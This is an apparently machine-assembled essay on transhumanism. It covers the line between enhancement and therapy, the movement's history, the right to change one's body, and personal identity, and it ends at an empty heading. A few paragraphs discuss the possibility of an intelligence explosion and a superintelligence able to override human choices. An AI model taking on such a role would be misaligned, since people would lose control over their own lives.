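# Choosing One's Own Traits: The Transhumanist Case for Enhancement and the Problem of Superintelligence

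## What transhumanists mean by enhancement and by superintelligence

Transhumanism is an intellectual and cultural movement whose members want people to use science and technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. They hope to slow or end ageing, sharpen memory and reasoning, and give people more control over their moods. They think each person should be free to decide which of these changes to make. Some expect the changes to eventually produce *posthumans*, beings who descend from humans or were once human, and whose basic capacities greatly exceed the human range. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* gives the examples of an indefinite span of healthy life and a far greater intellect than anyone now has.

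Many transhumanists have predicted machines much more intelligent than any human. That prediction is awkward for them because someone who had chosen all their own traits might still live at the mercy of a far more capable machine, and it is unclear how much the choice would then be worth.

### Enhancement and therapy

An enhancement is an intervention that raises a capacity or changes a trait beyond what treating illness requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2026) says that writers on the subject usually mean biomedical interventions, such as drugs, surgery, implants and changes to genes. Music lessons and glasses also improve people, but hardly anyone objects to them. *Radical* enhancement raises a capacity far above the highest level any human has reached.

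Whether a drug or operation is an enhancement depends on who receives it and why. Surgery that strengthens an ankle is therapy for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, distinguished the two mainly by how the patient's starting condition compares with the norm. As a result, companies can almost always develop a product for some illness first. A drug that improved memory would probably reach the market as a treatment for neurological disease, and healthy people would then find ways to get it. Regulators who worry about enhancement therefore have to watch how people use a treatment, since blocking its development would also block the therapy.

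The norm is hard to define. If therapy means restoring a person to the level of functioning usual for humans of the same age and sex, vaccines don't qualify, because doctors give them to healthy people and they can raise resistance to a disease above the ordinary level. Few people conclude that vaccination lies outside medicine, so the usual solution is to define therapy and prevention by their relation to disease. DRZE, the German reference centre for ethics in the life sciences, counts vaccines as medicine because they protect against particular illnesses, and holds that enhancement has no such connection.

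Growth hormone is a hard case for the repaired definition. Imagine two very short boys of the same height. One has a pituitary gland that makes too little growth hormone, while the other makes a normal amount and has no diagnosable condition. By the disease test, injections of the hormone treat the first boy and enhance the second. Yet Fox observes in *The New Atlantis* that neither boy is responsible for his size and that both will face the same taunts at school. A doctor replying in *Case and Commentary* (2005), a discussion of one clinical case in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, adds that both children have the same complaint, which is that they are short and would like to be taller.

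In that case, the parents of a healthy short boy named David tell their doctor that they see growth hormone as an investment in his future, at least as important as private schooling. Another reply in the same *Case and Commentary* reports that such requests became common after American regulators approved the hormone for short children with no diagnosed deficiency, although specialists still disagreed about whether it made these children grow. *Growth Promotion Ethics and the Challenge to Resist Cosmetic Endocrinology* (2017) calls for guidelines that advise against treating most short children, partly because newer evidence weakens the assumption that shortness is a disability.

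Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, calls height a positional benefit, meaning that being tall helps only as long as other people are shorter. A better immune system is worth having even if everyone has one, and Bostrom thinks society should promote enhancements of that sort but not purely positional ones.

A few philosophers would drop the distinction between therapy and enhancement altogether. A book review published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) quotes a definition under which any biological or psychological change that improves a person's chances of a good life is an enhancement. The reviewer fairly objects that this is too broad to identify what people are arguing about, because it also covers sports training, moral teaching and all good medical practice. The narrower definition has unclear boundaries, but it does identify the disputed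 cases. It doesn't show that they are wrong, since someone can accept that the hormone would enhance David and still think he should have it.

### Three routes, and who chooses

The genetic route covers three practices. *Somatic* changes affect only the person who receives them. One example is Casgevy, a treatment for sickle-cell disease that British and American regulators approved in late 2023. Doctors remove blood stem cells from the patient, have them edited, and return them to the patient's body. Casgevy is therapy, but a similar technique might one day be used for enhancement. *Heritable* changes are made in embryos, eggs or sperm and pass to descendants. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. As with a vaccine, it is hard to say whether protecting a healthy person from disease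 in this way counts as therapy or enhancement.

In *embryo selection*, parents choose which embryo to implant after in vitro fertilisation (IVF), without altering any genes. Some companies now sell parents genetic scores that predict traits of the future child. Bostrom takes an example from the philosopher Julian Savulescu, in which a couple have two embryos that are identical except that one has a defective gene that predisposes to asthma. Savulescu thinks the couple ought to choose the embryo without the defective gene, and that others may try to persuade them but may not force them.

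Drugs are the most familiar means of enhancement. Doctors prescribe Ritalin for severe hyperactivity, and healthy students take it to study for longer. Other means of enhancement use devices. Researchers tested some forms of non-surgical brain stimulation on healthy volunteers, to see whether they became more creative, before using them as therapy, which reverses the usual order. A brain–computer interface (BCI) connects the brain to a computer and reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. Paralysed people with implanted BCIs have moved a cursor and typed by thought.

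Adults who take a stimulant or accept an implant choose for themselves. With heritable editing and embryo selection, the parents choose because the child cannot. David's parents are also choosing for him, even though the hormone is an ordinary drug, so the technique alone doesn't tell us who decides. Anders Sandberg's *Morphological Freedom* (2013) defends a right to modify oneself as one wishes or to refuse modification, but confines the argument to informed, consenting adults. Bostrom's defence of individual choice extends to the reproductive freedom of parents. The distinction matters for the whole dispute because the claim that enhancement lets people decide what kind of person to be fits the adult well but the embryo badly.

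### How the movement began

The British biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, and many histories start there. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) traces his use of the word back to a private note from February 1951 and a lecture in Washington that April. The French engineer Jean Coutrot had already used *transhumanisme* in 1937 for an ideology that would unite different groups of people.

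Huxley's idea of transhumanism was quite different from the modern one. In his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, he describes "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and he wants this for humanity as a whole rather than for a few individuals. He proposes to achieve it through education, techniques of spiritual development, a better social environment and a policy to check population growth, and he doesn't propose implants or drugs.

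Huxley also supported eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. According to Bostrom, American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963, and the German programme ended in mass murder. Today's transhumanists condemn those programmes. Sandberg argues that governments and large organisations have committed the worst abuses of biomedicine, so decisions about bodies should be left to individuals, whose mistakes do less damage. Critics see the same history as a reason for caution about transhumanism as a whole, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it tends to leave advocates having to show how their proposals differ from earlier eugenics.

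The organised movement dates from around 1990. Max More, who had moved from Britain to California, and Tom Morrow launched *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, a metaphor for a system's intelligence, vitality and capacity to improve. In a 1990 essay, More gave transhumanism its modern definition, as a philosophy that seeks to use science and technology to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form. More writes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that Huxley's earlier use of the word came to light only years later. The Extropians, as More's circle called themselves, made self-transformation one of their principles and leaned libertarian at first. They expected individuals to transcend themselves, each in their own way, rather than the whole species together as Huxley had hoped.

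An international group of 22 authors, including More and Bostrom, wrote *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). It favours "wide personal choice" over technologies that include memory aids, life extension and reproductive techniques. The 2009 version also warns that the misuse of new technologies could destroy most or all of what people value, and makes reducing such risks an urgent priority.

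Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in the same year. They hoped to make the movement more academically respectable and free of the cultish air that some critics saw in its earlier gatherings. Bostrom went on to teach at Oxford and defended enhancement in philosophy journals. In 2002 he also introduced the idea of an *existential risk*, which could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He ranked superintelligent machines high on his list of such risks.

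### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that no human can beat does not qualify, because it greatly exceeds human performance only at chess. As of late 2026, AI systems outperform human specialists in some fields and fall short of them in others, so no publicly known system meets the definition.

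The idea that a superintelligence might arrive suddenly comes from a 1965 argument by the statistician I. J. Good. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) describes a version in which humans need only build something slightly more intelligent than themselves to start the sequence. He notes that because the improvements might be in software, they could come very quickly, perhaps before anyone could interrupt them.

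Good's argument shows that machines could take over the work of improving machines. Whether an explosion follows depends on whether the gains hold up and how long each round takes, which his argument leaves open. If every machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself on an invented scale of ability, then after 25 rounds the latest machine is more than ten times as able as the original. If each gain is instead half the size of the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many rounds there are.

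In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Bostrom reported in 2005 that some transhumanists thought a sudden transformation likely, while others expected that AI would not bring any very abrupt change.

Transhumanists took the possibility of superintelligence seriously from early on. Max More calls the intelligence explosion a central and persistent concern of the movement. Goertzel, in *The Extropian Creed*, names the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the well-known figures behind Extropianism. Minsky had said in 1970 that if humans were lucky, the computers "might decide to keep us as pets". More also records that some transhumanists, including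 a few libertarians, imagine a superintelligence one day acting as a guide or governor. That idea is in tension with a philosophy of self-direction.

### The dispute in brief

The objection that follows from all this takes four steps:

1. People should be free to choose their own traits.
2. That freedom matters because it makes them the authors of their own lives.
3. A superintelligence could override their choices at will.
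4. So enhancement alone does not secure the freedom that made it worth wanting.

Sandberg provides much of the support for the second step by treating self-creation as a deep human drive and bodily change as one way to pursue it. Sparrow defends the third step and argues that it holds even if the superintelligence is kind. He calls the problem domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere in one's choices without being able to control that power, whether or not it is ever used. The conclusion also requires the assumption that a freedom people keep only by someone else's permission is not secure.

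A transhumanist can dispute several steps of this argument. Pearce, whose main aim is to abolish suffering, relies less on the second step and might lose little if a machine held power and kept everyone happy. Others would deny the third step because they think people can keep control of such a machine, or can become its equals by enhancing themselves far enough or merging with it. Even if the argument succeeds, it only gives a reason to doubt that a drug that improves memory makes anyone less dependent on whoever or whatever holds the greater power. It doesn't give a reason to refuse the drug.

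## The right to change one's own body and mind

Transhumanists call the freedom to choose one's own traits *morphological freedom*. Max More used the phrase in "Technological Self-Transformation", a 1993 article in the Extropy Institute's magazine *Extropy*. He meant the ability to change one's bodily form at will, through means including surgery, genetic engineering and uploading (copying a mind onto a computer). In a 2001 talk in Berlin, Sandberg turned it into a right to modify oneself as one wishes or to refuse modification.

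The ability to change one's body or mind depends on what technology exists and who can get it. Nobody in 1950 could have their genes edited, and someone who can't afford the treatment today still can't. The right to make such changes concerns how other people must behave, so a person can have it before the technology exists. Sandberg adds in *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body* (2017) that the right expands as new techniques appear, much as freedom of speech came to cover new media.

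### From the right to life to the right to change

Sandberg borrows a method from libertarian writers, who derive some rights from others. His argument runs as follows:

1. People have a right to life, so nobody may prevent them from surviving. Without this right the others would be useless.
2. They have a right to seek happiness, since there is little point in protecting a life that has no chance of being happy.
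3. Both rights require freedom of action. People have to act in their own interest to survive, and because they disagree about what happiness is, each must be free to pursue their own idea of it.
4. Freedom requires a right to one's own body. Anyone who can threaten or alter a person's body can make that person obey.
5. People who are free, and whose bodies are their own, may therefore change those bodies. If someone's happiness depends on dyeing their hair or changing sex, a ban takes away their freedom to pursue it.

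He extends the argument to the mind. Thinking happens in the body, so freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity. A ban on altering the brain would keep people from mental states they could otherwise reach.

The fourth step explains well why other people must leave my body alone. The fifth needs more support, because a right to stop others from interfering with my body doesn't by itself permit me to change it however I like. It relies on the general freedom in step three, which can be restricted for a good enough reason. The derivation therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to forbid a change, but it doesn't show that nobody could meet it. In 2001 Sandberg made the stronger claim that it is never acceptable to overrule someone's morphological freedom, whatever the social circumstances. By 2017 Sandberg accepted that other moral duties limit it.

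He calls the right to change one's own body and mind a negative right, meaning that it only obliges other people not to interfere. If I want green skin, nobody may stop me, but nobody has to help me or pay for it. The same duty protects people who want to stay as they are, since forcing a change on someone interferes with their body at least as much as preventing one.

### The health official

Sandberg thinks the most compelling reason to recognise the right may be that it protects people from coercive medicine. He imagines a near future in which doctors can restore function to many disabled people, and an official in a national health service is tempted to make the cure compulsory because disability is expensive. Many patients would welcome the cure. Others have spent years building a life and a self-image around their disability, and would experience being forced to take it as an attack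 on their dignity.

A ban on forced treatment would only partly help these people, because the official could still announce that anyone who refuses the cure is irresponsible and wastes public money. Sandberg therefore wants society to protect the right to have a different body through laws against discrimination and a public ethic of tolerance. He also expects such a right to last longer than a simple ban. People support a ban while a technology frightens them, and the fear fades as the technology becomes familiar. A right that also lets people use the technology keeps the support of everyone who wants to use it. For this reason, and because he distrusts governments' record in medicine, he thinks any future democratic society will need morphological freedom.

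The example asks for more than a negative right can give. An employer who turns away a disabled applicant hasn't touched anyone's body. Cochlear implants, which convert sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve, raise the same difficulty. Sandberg mentions them as a treatment that some people want and others don't. Take a woman who has been deaf from birth, uses sign language and refuses an implant. His right clearly protects her refusal, but it gives her no claim to a publicly funded interpreter. If the health service stops paying for one because she could have had the implant, it puts heavy pressure on her to accept an operation that it may not order. (When the patient is a deaf child the parents decide, which raises different questions.)

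Sandberg expected the disability movement to be a natural ally, but Melinda Hall argues in *Second Thoughts on Disability and Enhancement* (2019) that the case for radical enhancement relies on denigrating disabled bodies and lives, despite transhumanists' claims to be allies. Sandberg replies that critics of this kind overlook the pluralism in the idea. There are different kinds of strength, intelligence and beauty, and no body could be best in all of them, so a freedom to choose one's body doesn't push everyone towards one "supernormal" type. This is a fair defence of his own position. Hall also has in mind writers who say that people have a moral obligation to enhance, and his reply defends them less well, because such an obligation requires a ranking of bodies.

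### The limits Sandberg accepts

Many defenders of enhancement appeal only to autonomy, meaning the freedom to do as one likes without harming others. Hopkins (2008), in *Is enhancement worthy of being a right?*, objects that autonomy supports a right to impair oneself just as much as a right to enhance oneself. He compares the appeal to a teenager's demand to stay out late "because it's my life". He prefers to base the right on people's interests, meaning the things they need to flourish, such as health, friendship and knowledge. A right can also be based on human nature, if all humans naturally share certain ends.

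Sandberg takes up these three possible grounds and finds that each one limits the right. If the right rests on a demanding idea of autonomy, as the capacity to govern oneself by reason, it can't cover changes that undermine that capacity. If it rests on interests, it doesn't cover changes that would defeat the person's own interests. His example is someone who wants to lower their intelligence permanently, which he thinks would be bad for nearly anyone. If it rests on human nature, and the drive to change oneself is central to that nature, then the capacity for self-change is the one thing a person may not give up. He doesn't choose among the three, so he leaves the exact boundary open. In a blog post, *Review of the cyborg bill of rights 1.0*, he says that people will have to find some of the limits by experiment, and that those who modify themselves shouldn't place undue burdens on everyone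 else.

Danger also limits this right, but Sandberg finds it hard to weigh physical risk against benefits as personal as art or spiritual experience. He looks instead at whether people handle the risk responsibly. The 2017 chapter suggests asking whether the person would still want the procedure if a doctor could supervise it and provide complete pain relief. Someone who wants the result would be relieved, while someone who mainly wants pain or attention would lose interest.

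He also expects people to limit their own enhancement. He cites a survey by Riis, Simmons and Goodwin in which between 35 and 54 per cent of students were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes and rote memory, but only 9 per cent would enhance their kindness. The students were reluctant to alter traits they regarded as central to who they were.

### Self-ownership and changes that cannot be undone

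Sandberg ties morphological freedom closely to self-ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes full self-ownership as owning oneself in just the way one can own an object, with rights to use it, keep others from using it, and sell it, rent it out or give it away. Self-ownership appeals to people partly because it explains why assault is wrong but a voluntary boxing match is not. More's use of the term was looser. In a 1996 email, More listed self-esteem, personal responsibility and respect for others among its components, and two years later he considered renaming the principle "Personal Autonomy" because ownership is mainly a political concept.

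An owner may alter or destroy what they own, so full self-ownership covers permanent changes to oneself. But it also seems to let people sell themselves into slavery. In *Slavery contracts and inalienable rights*, the philosopher Roderick Long reports that libertarians disagree about this and that Robert Nozick would have allowed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, those who agree with Nozick typically argue that the right to exercise one's autonomy matters more than protecting that autonomy. Sandberg can't easily agree, because he calls morphological freedom inalienable. He argues that nobody could take it from a person without removing something important to being a person.

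Slavery differs from a tattoo because the slave loses control over later choices. Erik Sprague, a performer who calls himself the Lizardman, has permanently changed his appearance with tattoos, implants, sharpened teeth and a split tongue, but he can still decide what to do next. Sandberg observes that such modifications would lose most of their meaning if people could reverse them.

The wish to amputate a healthy limb is a harder case. *CRISPR, a Crossroads in Genetic Intervention* (2016) notes growing research and debate about adults who deliberately disable themselves by surgery or chemicals, including a case of intentional self-blinding. Amputation lowers a capacity, so it isn't an enhancement, but a right to modify one's body as one wishes still covers it. Self-ownership permits it, and so does the autonomy ground if the patient is competent and informed, because losing a leg doesn't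 impair reasoning. The interests ground counts against the operation unless the patient's distress is so severe that losing the leg would leave them better off, which only evidence about how such patients fare could settle. The patient would probably pass Sandberg's pain-relief test, since the aim is to be rid of the leg. Still, no surgeon would have a duty to operate, and hardly anyone could do it safely alone.

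A drug could, in principle, remove the user's wish to stop taking it. Sandberg set such cases aside in 2001, listing deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems among the situations in which consent becomes problematic. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, calls addiction "chemical slavery" and argues that anyone who rejects political slavery for the sake of autonomy should reject addiction too. That argument relies on the way drugs such as heroin impair judgment, but this hypothetical drug might leave judgment intact and remove only the desire to stop. Its users would say they were happy to continue whether or not the drug was good for them, so their answer would not be evidence of consent.

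Everything then depends on the decision to take the first dose, which the user can never correct. Someone who values exercising autonomy more than protecting it could accept that. On Sandberg's later view, the right probably doesn't extend that far, at least if governing oneself includes being able to reconsider. If the drug wears off, the user could partly remedy the problem by arranging in advance to go without it after a year and then choose again.

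### When refusing costs a job

Sandberg's account assumes informed, consenting adults. Competition can make their consent doubtful even when nobody uses force. Suppose five colleagues compete for one £9,000 bonus. Treat the contest as a lottery in which each colleague has one ticket, or two if they take a drug that improves concentration. The drug's price and side effects together cost each user £500.

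| Who takes the drug | Whose prospects | Chance of the bonus | Average gain after the drug's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Any of the five | 1 in 5 | £1,800 |
| One colleague | The one who takes it | 2 in 6 | £2,500 |
| Four colleagues | The one who refuses | 1 in 9 | £1,000 |
| All five | Any of the five | 2 in 10 | £1,300 |

Each colleague does better by taking the drug, however many of the others take it. Once all five do, the extra tickets cancel out, and each is £500 worse off than if the drug had never existed. The same applies to a positional benefit such as height. If growth hormone made every boy in a class five centimetres taller, none would gain an advantage over the others, but all would have had the injections.

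Few drugs would be purely positional. Suppose this one also improves each user's work, and the employer pays users £700 more as a result. If all five take the drug, each can expect £2,000, up from £1,800 without it. A lone refuser still gets only £1,000. A drug can therefore benefit a group overall and still make refusing it very expensive.

Lee (2024), in *Unfreedom or Mere Inability?*, offers a way to describe the position of someone who refuses enhancement. Philosophers traditionally distinguish mere inability, which is natural, from unfreedom, which society imposes. Lee argues that enhancement can turn mere inability into unfreedom. Nobody thinks a worker is unfree because she can't concentrate for sixteen hours. But once a drug makes that possible and her employer expects it, other people's decisions have turned her ordinary limits into a barrier.

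A rule barring employers from requiring such drugs would protect the right to refuse them and leave everyone free to take them. It wouldn't change any figure in the table, though, because the pressure there comes from colleagues who freely choose to take the drug. To remove that pressure, the firm would have to change the prize or restrict the drug for everyone, as sports do.

Dale Carrico, in *The Politics of Morphological Freedom* (2006), thinks the problem extends beyond particular drugs. Carrico supports morphological freedom but rejects Sandberg's negative version of it, because agreements that look voluntary often result from threats, misinformation or unfairness. Carrico thinks real consent requires trustworthy information, a guaranteed basic income and healthcare for all. Someone with these protections could turn down a job that required taking a drug. Carrico also warns against treating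 "enhancement" as a neutral word, since doing so can present one group's idea of the best body as an objective standard.

Sandberg replies that this is mostly the familiar dispute between liberals and social democrats over resources, and has little to do with what morphological freedom is. He says in the blog post that he is delighted others want society to help people transform themselves, but he worries about who would pay and who would set the priorities. His reply is effective against the claim that a right to change one's body must come with funding, but less effective on the question of consent. Sandberg restricts his argument to consenting adults, so he needs to explain when poverty or pressure makes consent unreliable, and that explanation will have to consider people's resources.

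González Arribas (2025), in *The Freedom Argument in the Debate on Genetic Enhancement*, finds morphological freedom hard to reconcile with social equality and wants democratic control over genetic enhancement. Sandberg also answers the complaint that only the rich will benefit, arguing that technologies get cheaper and spread within less than a human generation, so restricting them may only keep prices high. If he is right about prices, more people will benefit from traits such as resistance to disease, but positional traits, which help people only by putting them ahead of others, will lose their advantage sooner.

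### The unmodified body

The Cambridge philosopher Clare Chambers also starts from social pressure, but she is concerned with bodies that people leave alone. In *Can Our Bodies Ever Be Good Enough?*, Chambers and Earp (2023) discuss her defence of the "unmodified body", a body that is "allowed to be good enough just as it is". She doesn't mean a body that has never been changed, which would be impossible because even eating and exercise change it. She accepts that people have a right to modify themselves, but adds that they also have a right to live in a society that doesn't constantly tell them their bodies are wrong.

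Her evidence is about appearance. She cites a large study in which 70 per cent of women felt media pressure to have a perfect body, and says that two-thirds of men feel ashamed of their bodies. She argues that standards of appearance follow existing hierarchies of sex, race, class and disability. Judgments about function can be just as cultural. Western doctors typically offer to remove a baby's extra finger, although one could equally see it as adding to the child's dexterity.

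Sandberg replies that people transform themselves because they want to become better, not because they are unhappy with who they are. He expects new tools to increase diversity, since some people will always adopt unusual changes and others will define themselves by refusing. His prediction seems plausible for what he calls extensions, which add abilities humans never had. One man he describes can sense magnetic fields through a magnet in his fingertip, and nobody is under pressure to copy him. The prediction is less plausible for looks, height or concentration at work, where people compete on a shared scale.

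Chambers doesn't ask individuals to resist the pressure. Fitting in brings benefits, and she thinks a duty to give them up would be too demanding and inconsistent with liberty. Her position is therefore compatible with the right Sandberg defends, since she denies only that having this right is enough to make a choice free.

### Whether a body is only one's own

Another objection is that changing one's own body can affect other people. The journalist Sarah Sloat, in *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy*, quotes a Transhumanist Bill of Rights that would let people change their physical attributes or intelligence however they want, as long as they hurt nobody else. Her main worry is heritable editing, because scientists can't reliably predict its effects on later generations. Sandberg's version of the right largely avoids this objection because it covers only adults who change themselves,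 so parents who want to edit an embryo need a separate argument.

People also have duties to those alive now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Locke accepted a form of self-ownership but limited it by a duty to help others when their survival depends on that help. A father who is the only support of two small children might want to try a gene therapy that could kill him. Those who reject Locke's limit typically say that such a duty makes him partly a slave. But taking the risk can be wrong even if no one has the right to stop him by force. A negative right protects him only from interference, so the children's other relatives can still blame him.

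*An Innate Despair* (2024) objects to the idea of owning a body. It argues that morphological freedom makes the body external to the person, something to replace or correct, when the body ought to be the basis of who someone is. Sandberg's derivation assumes the reverse. He sees no dividing line between body and mind, so he extends freedom of thought to a right to alter the brain. *Philosophy of the Body* (2026), which draws on medieval Islamic thought, adds that humans have always shaped themselves through their bodies and surroundings, and that biotechnology continues the practice. Its test is whether a given kind of self-shaping helps an embodied person to flourish, which is stricter than Sandberg's original test of what the person desires. A patient who wants a healthy leg removed would meet Sandberg's test but might not meet the stricter one.

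## Self-creation, and whether the person who chooses survives the change

Some enhancements would alter memory, mood or character, which many people regard as part of who they are. Transhumanists welcome this, because it would let people choose their identity as well as their abilities. But if a change is deep enough, it is unclear whether the person who chose it would still exist to benefit from it.

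An invented case makes the views easier to compare. Nadia is a forty-year-old barrister with an ordinary memory, a husband and two children. Her doctor offers her a pill that would permanently double her memory, letting her master a case file in half the time and recall conversations from years ago. The pill would also weaken her attachment to her family. She would keep her promises to them and wish them well, but miss them less when she was away and care less about how their lives went. She knows all this, and nobody is pressing her to take the pill.

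### Two meanings of identity

In *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, DeGrazia (2005) distinguishes two senses of "identity". *Numerical identity* means being one and the same individual over time. A car keeps its numerical identity when a garage replaces some of its parts. *Narrative identity* is a person's conception of herself, including her central values, the story she would tell about her life, and the people and roles she identifies with. A teenager in an identity crisis is unsure what matters to her, but nobody doubts that she is still the same individual.

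Philosophers disagree about what keeps a person numerically the same. On the psychological approach, a person persists through some continuity of mental life, such as memories, intentions that the person later carries out, or a lasting capacity for consciousness. On the biological approach, which DeGrazia favours, a person exists as long as the human organism is alive, even in a permanent coma. Nadia survives on both approaches, because the organism that swallows the pill is the one that wakes up the next morning, and she still remembers her wedding and her law exams. With twice the memory, she may have more links to her past than before. The bioethicist Walter Glannon thought that gene therapy for cognitive or emotional disorders could change which person the patient is. DeGrazia replies, on similar grounds, that a patient who remembers life before the treatment and keeps most of his attitudes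 is still the same individual.

The pill is more likely to change Nadia's narrative identity. She may now think of herself as a mother first, and later as an advocate who happens to have children. DeGrazia suspects that much of the fear of becoming "a new person" comes from confusing the two meanings, as in this argument:

1. The technology alters a person's identity.
2. Altering a person's identity is highly problematic.
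3. So the technology is highly problematic.

Enhancement alters narrative identity, but only the loss of numerical identity is obviously terrible, because the person then ceases to exist. A critic can repair the argument by using "identity" to mean narrative identity throughout, but must then explain what is wrong with freely choosing to change one's own story.

Self-creation involves both kinds of identity. Nadia has to remain the same individual, or somebody else gets the benefit. Her narrative identity also has to change, because otherwise she has only gained an ability.

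### The case for making oneself

DeGrazia says that someone who deliberately shapes her own characteristics is both the first author and the protagonist of her life story. He examines seven traits that people might think nobody should alter: psychological style, personality, intelligence, the need for sleep, normal ageing, gender and membership of *Homo sapiens*. He points out that people already change several of these and nobody objects. Patients go to psychotherapy to become less anxious, and retired people do crosswords to keep their minds sharp. If the aim is acceptable, he sees no reason why a more effective means should be wrong merely because it works through genes. He is unsure only about ageing. He sees no objection to slowing it, but he doesn't know how to tell whether people should leave ageing itself alone.

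One of DeGrazia's imaginary characters, an academic named Darian, resembles Nadia. Darian wants genetic changes that would improve her average memory and reduce her need for sleep by a couple of hours. DeGrazia sees no objection to this based on Darian's identity. Nadia's case is harder, because he lists the capacity to care for others among the traits that would form a person's core, if people have one. Even so, he denies that changing a trait is wrong just because the trait is central. He would ask whether Nadia freely accepts the change and has a serious reason for it, and wanting to excel at her work is serious enough.

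Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and also that it could be good for most people now alive to become posthuman. These are separate claims. Suppose that Joseph Haydn had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, even by Bloggs's own standards. Bloggs would still gain nothing by becoming Haydn if that meant losing all his memories, goals and personality.

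Bostrom argues that posthuman lives could be good by looking at health, cognition and emotion, which people already work hard to improve. Those with the most ability seem at least as eager for more as everyone else. Gifted musicians tend to practise more than people with no ear for music. He thinks it would be odd if more ability stopped being worth having exactly at the top of the present human range. His evidence about the gifted is anecdotal, and he admits that some of them may be gifted because they wanted the ability more to begin with. He also compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley and has no reason to assume that everything valuable lies inside it. The comparison supports exploring, but the land outside could also contain terrible things, and Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched.

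Bostrom compares becoming posthuman with growing up to argue that people could survive the change. An adult has far greater mental powers than an infant and has lost a few, such as the ability to learn a new language without an accent. If a standard of identity is so strict that nobody could become posthuman and still meet it, he argues, then children don't meet it when they grow up either, and nobody thinks growing up is bad for them. He lists seven conditions under which it is most plausible that both numerical and narrative identity are preserved, and Nadia's pill meets only some of them.

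| Bostrom's condition | Nadia's pill |
|---|---|
| New or greater capacities come without the loss of old ones | No: she loses some of her capacity for attachment |
| The change is gradual | No, unless she takes it in small doses |
| The person chooses each step freely and competently | Yes |
| The new capacities leave room to exercise the old ones | Yes: a better memory doesn't stop her from spending time with her family |
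| Memories and many basic desires and dispositions remain | Her memories do, but her desires about her family weaken |
| Many relationships remain | Uncertain, and partly up to her family |
| The change fits the person's life story and self-conception | Only if her work is closer to the centre of her story than her family |

Bostrom doesn't insist on all seven, so he could accept that Nadia survives in every sense that matters. It is less clear that he would call the pill an improvement. He defines emotional capacity partly as the ability to respond to other people with appropriate feeling, so the pill raises one of his three capacities and lowers another. In his own sketch of someone starting to become posthuman, the person feels a deeper warmth for those they love. (The same person also stops spending weekends in the pub with old friends and finds new ones with more serious interests. Bostrom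 counts this as progress, though the old friends might not.)

Bostrom also accepts that a change can be bad for someone because of a commitment. In his example, Mr Bloggs would never act against his wife's deepest wishes, and she doesn't want him to become posthuman. If Nadia's husband doesn't want her to take the pill, taking it could be bad for her as well as for him. Bostrom thinks people could keep most of their commitments after enhancement, often better than before. Nadia, for example, would be less likely to forget her promise to pay the school fees. But a promise to love someone is harder to keep after taking a drug that weakens love.

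### Finding a self or making one

The bioethicist Carl Elliott describes a conflict in American culture between the ideals of self-creation and authenticity, or being true to who one really is. By the standard of authenticity, someone who moves to the city and forgets the people back on the farm is guilty of a kind of bad faith. In a passage that DeGrazia quotes, Elliott worries that making someone smarter or giving him a different personality means, in some sense, "transforming him into a new person". Nadia's case is close to the farm example, except that she would remember the people back home better than before but care about them less.

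Much of this debate grew up around the antidepressant Prozac. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer discussed patients who had no diagnosed illness and wanted the drug partly to change their personalities. DeGrazia reports that some of Kramer's patients, after taking Prozac for several months and then stopping, said they had felt fully like themselves only while on it. A critic who appeals to authenticity would say the drug had made them into someone else, but the patients thought it had let them be who they really were. Both descriptions assume that each patient had a true self before taking the drug, and differ only about what it was like. The patients' feelings can't show which description is right, since a drug that created a new and more comfortable self might feel just like one that uncovered an old self.

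DeGrazia rejects the assumption because he finds it implausible that a person has a true self whose defining traits are independent of how she understands and directs her own life. If people partly make themselves, he thinks, they need only be honest and autonomous to be authentic. On this view, Nadia would be inauthentic if she hid the pill from her husband, or if she took it only because her colleagues kept pressuring her, but not if she took it openly and freely.

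This is a good answer to the idea that the self is fixed, but part of Elliott's worry remains. Someone who creates herself must start with the values she already has. If Nadia's family matters more to her than anything else, the pill conflicts with the values she is using to decide. But a man who has spent his life seeking a violent father's approval might long for the weaker attachment the same pill would give him, and feel more like himself once he had it. Authenticity in this sense can therefore count for or against the pill, depending on who takes it.

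### Agar's species-relativism

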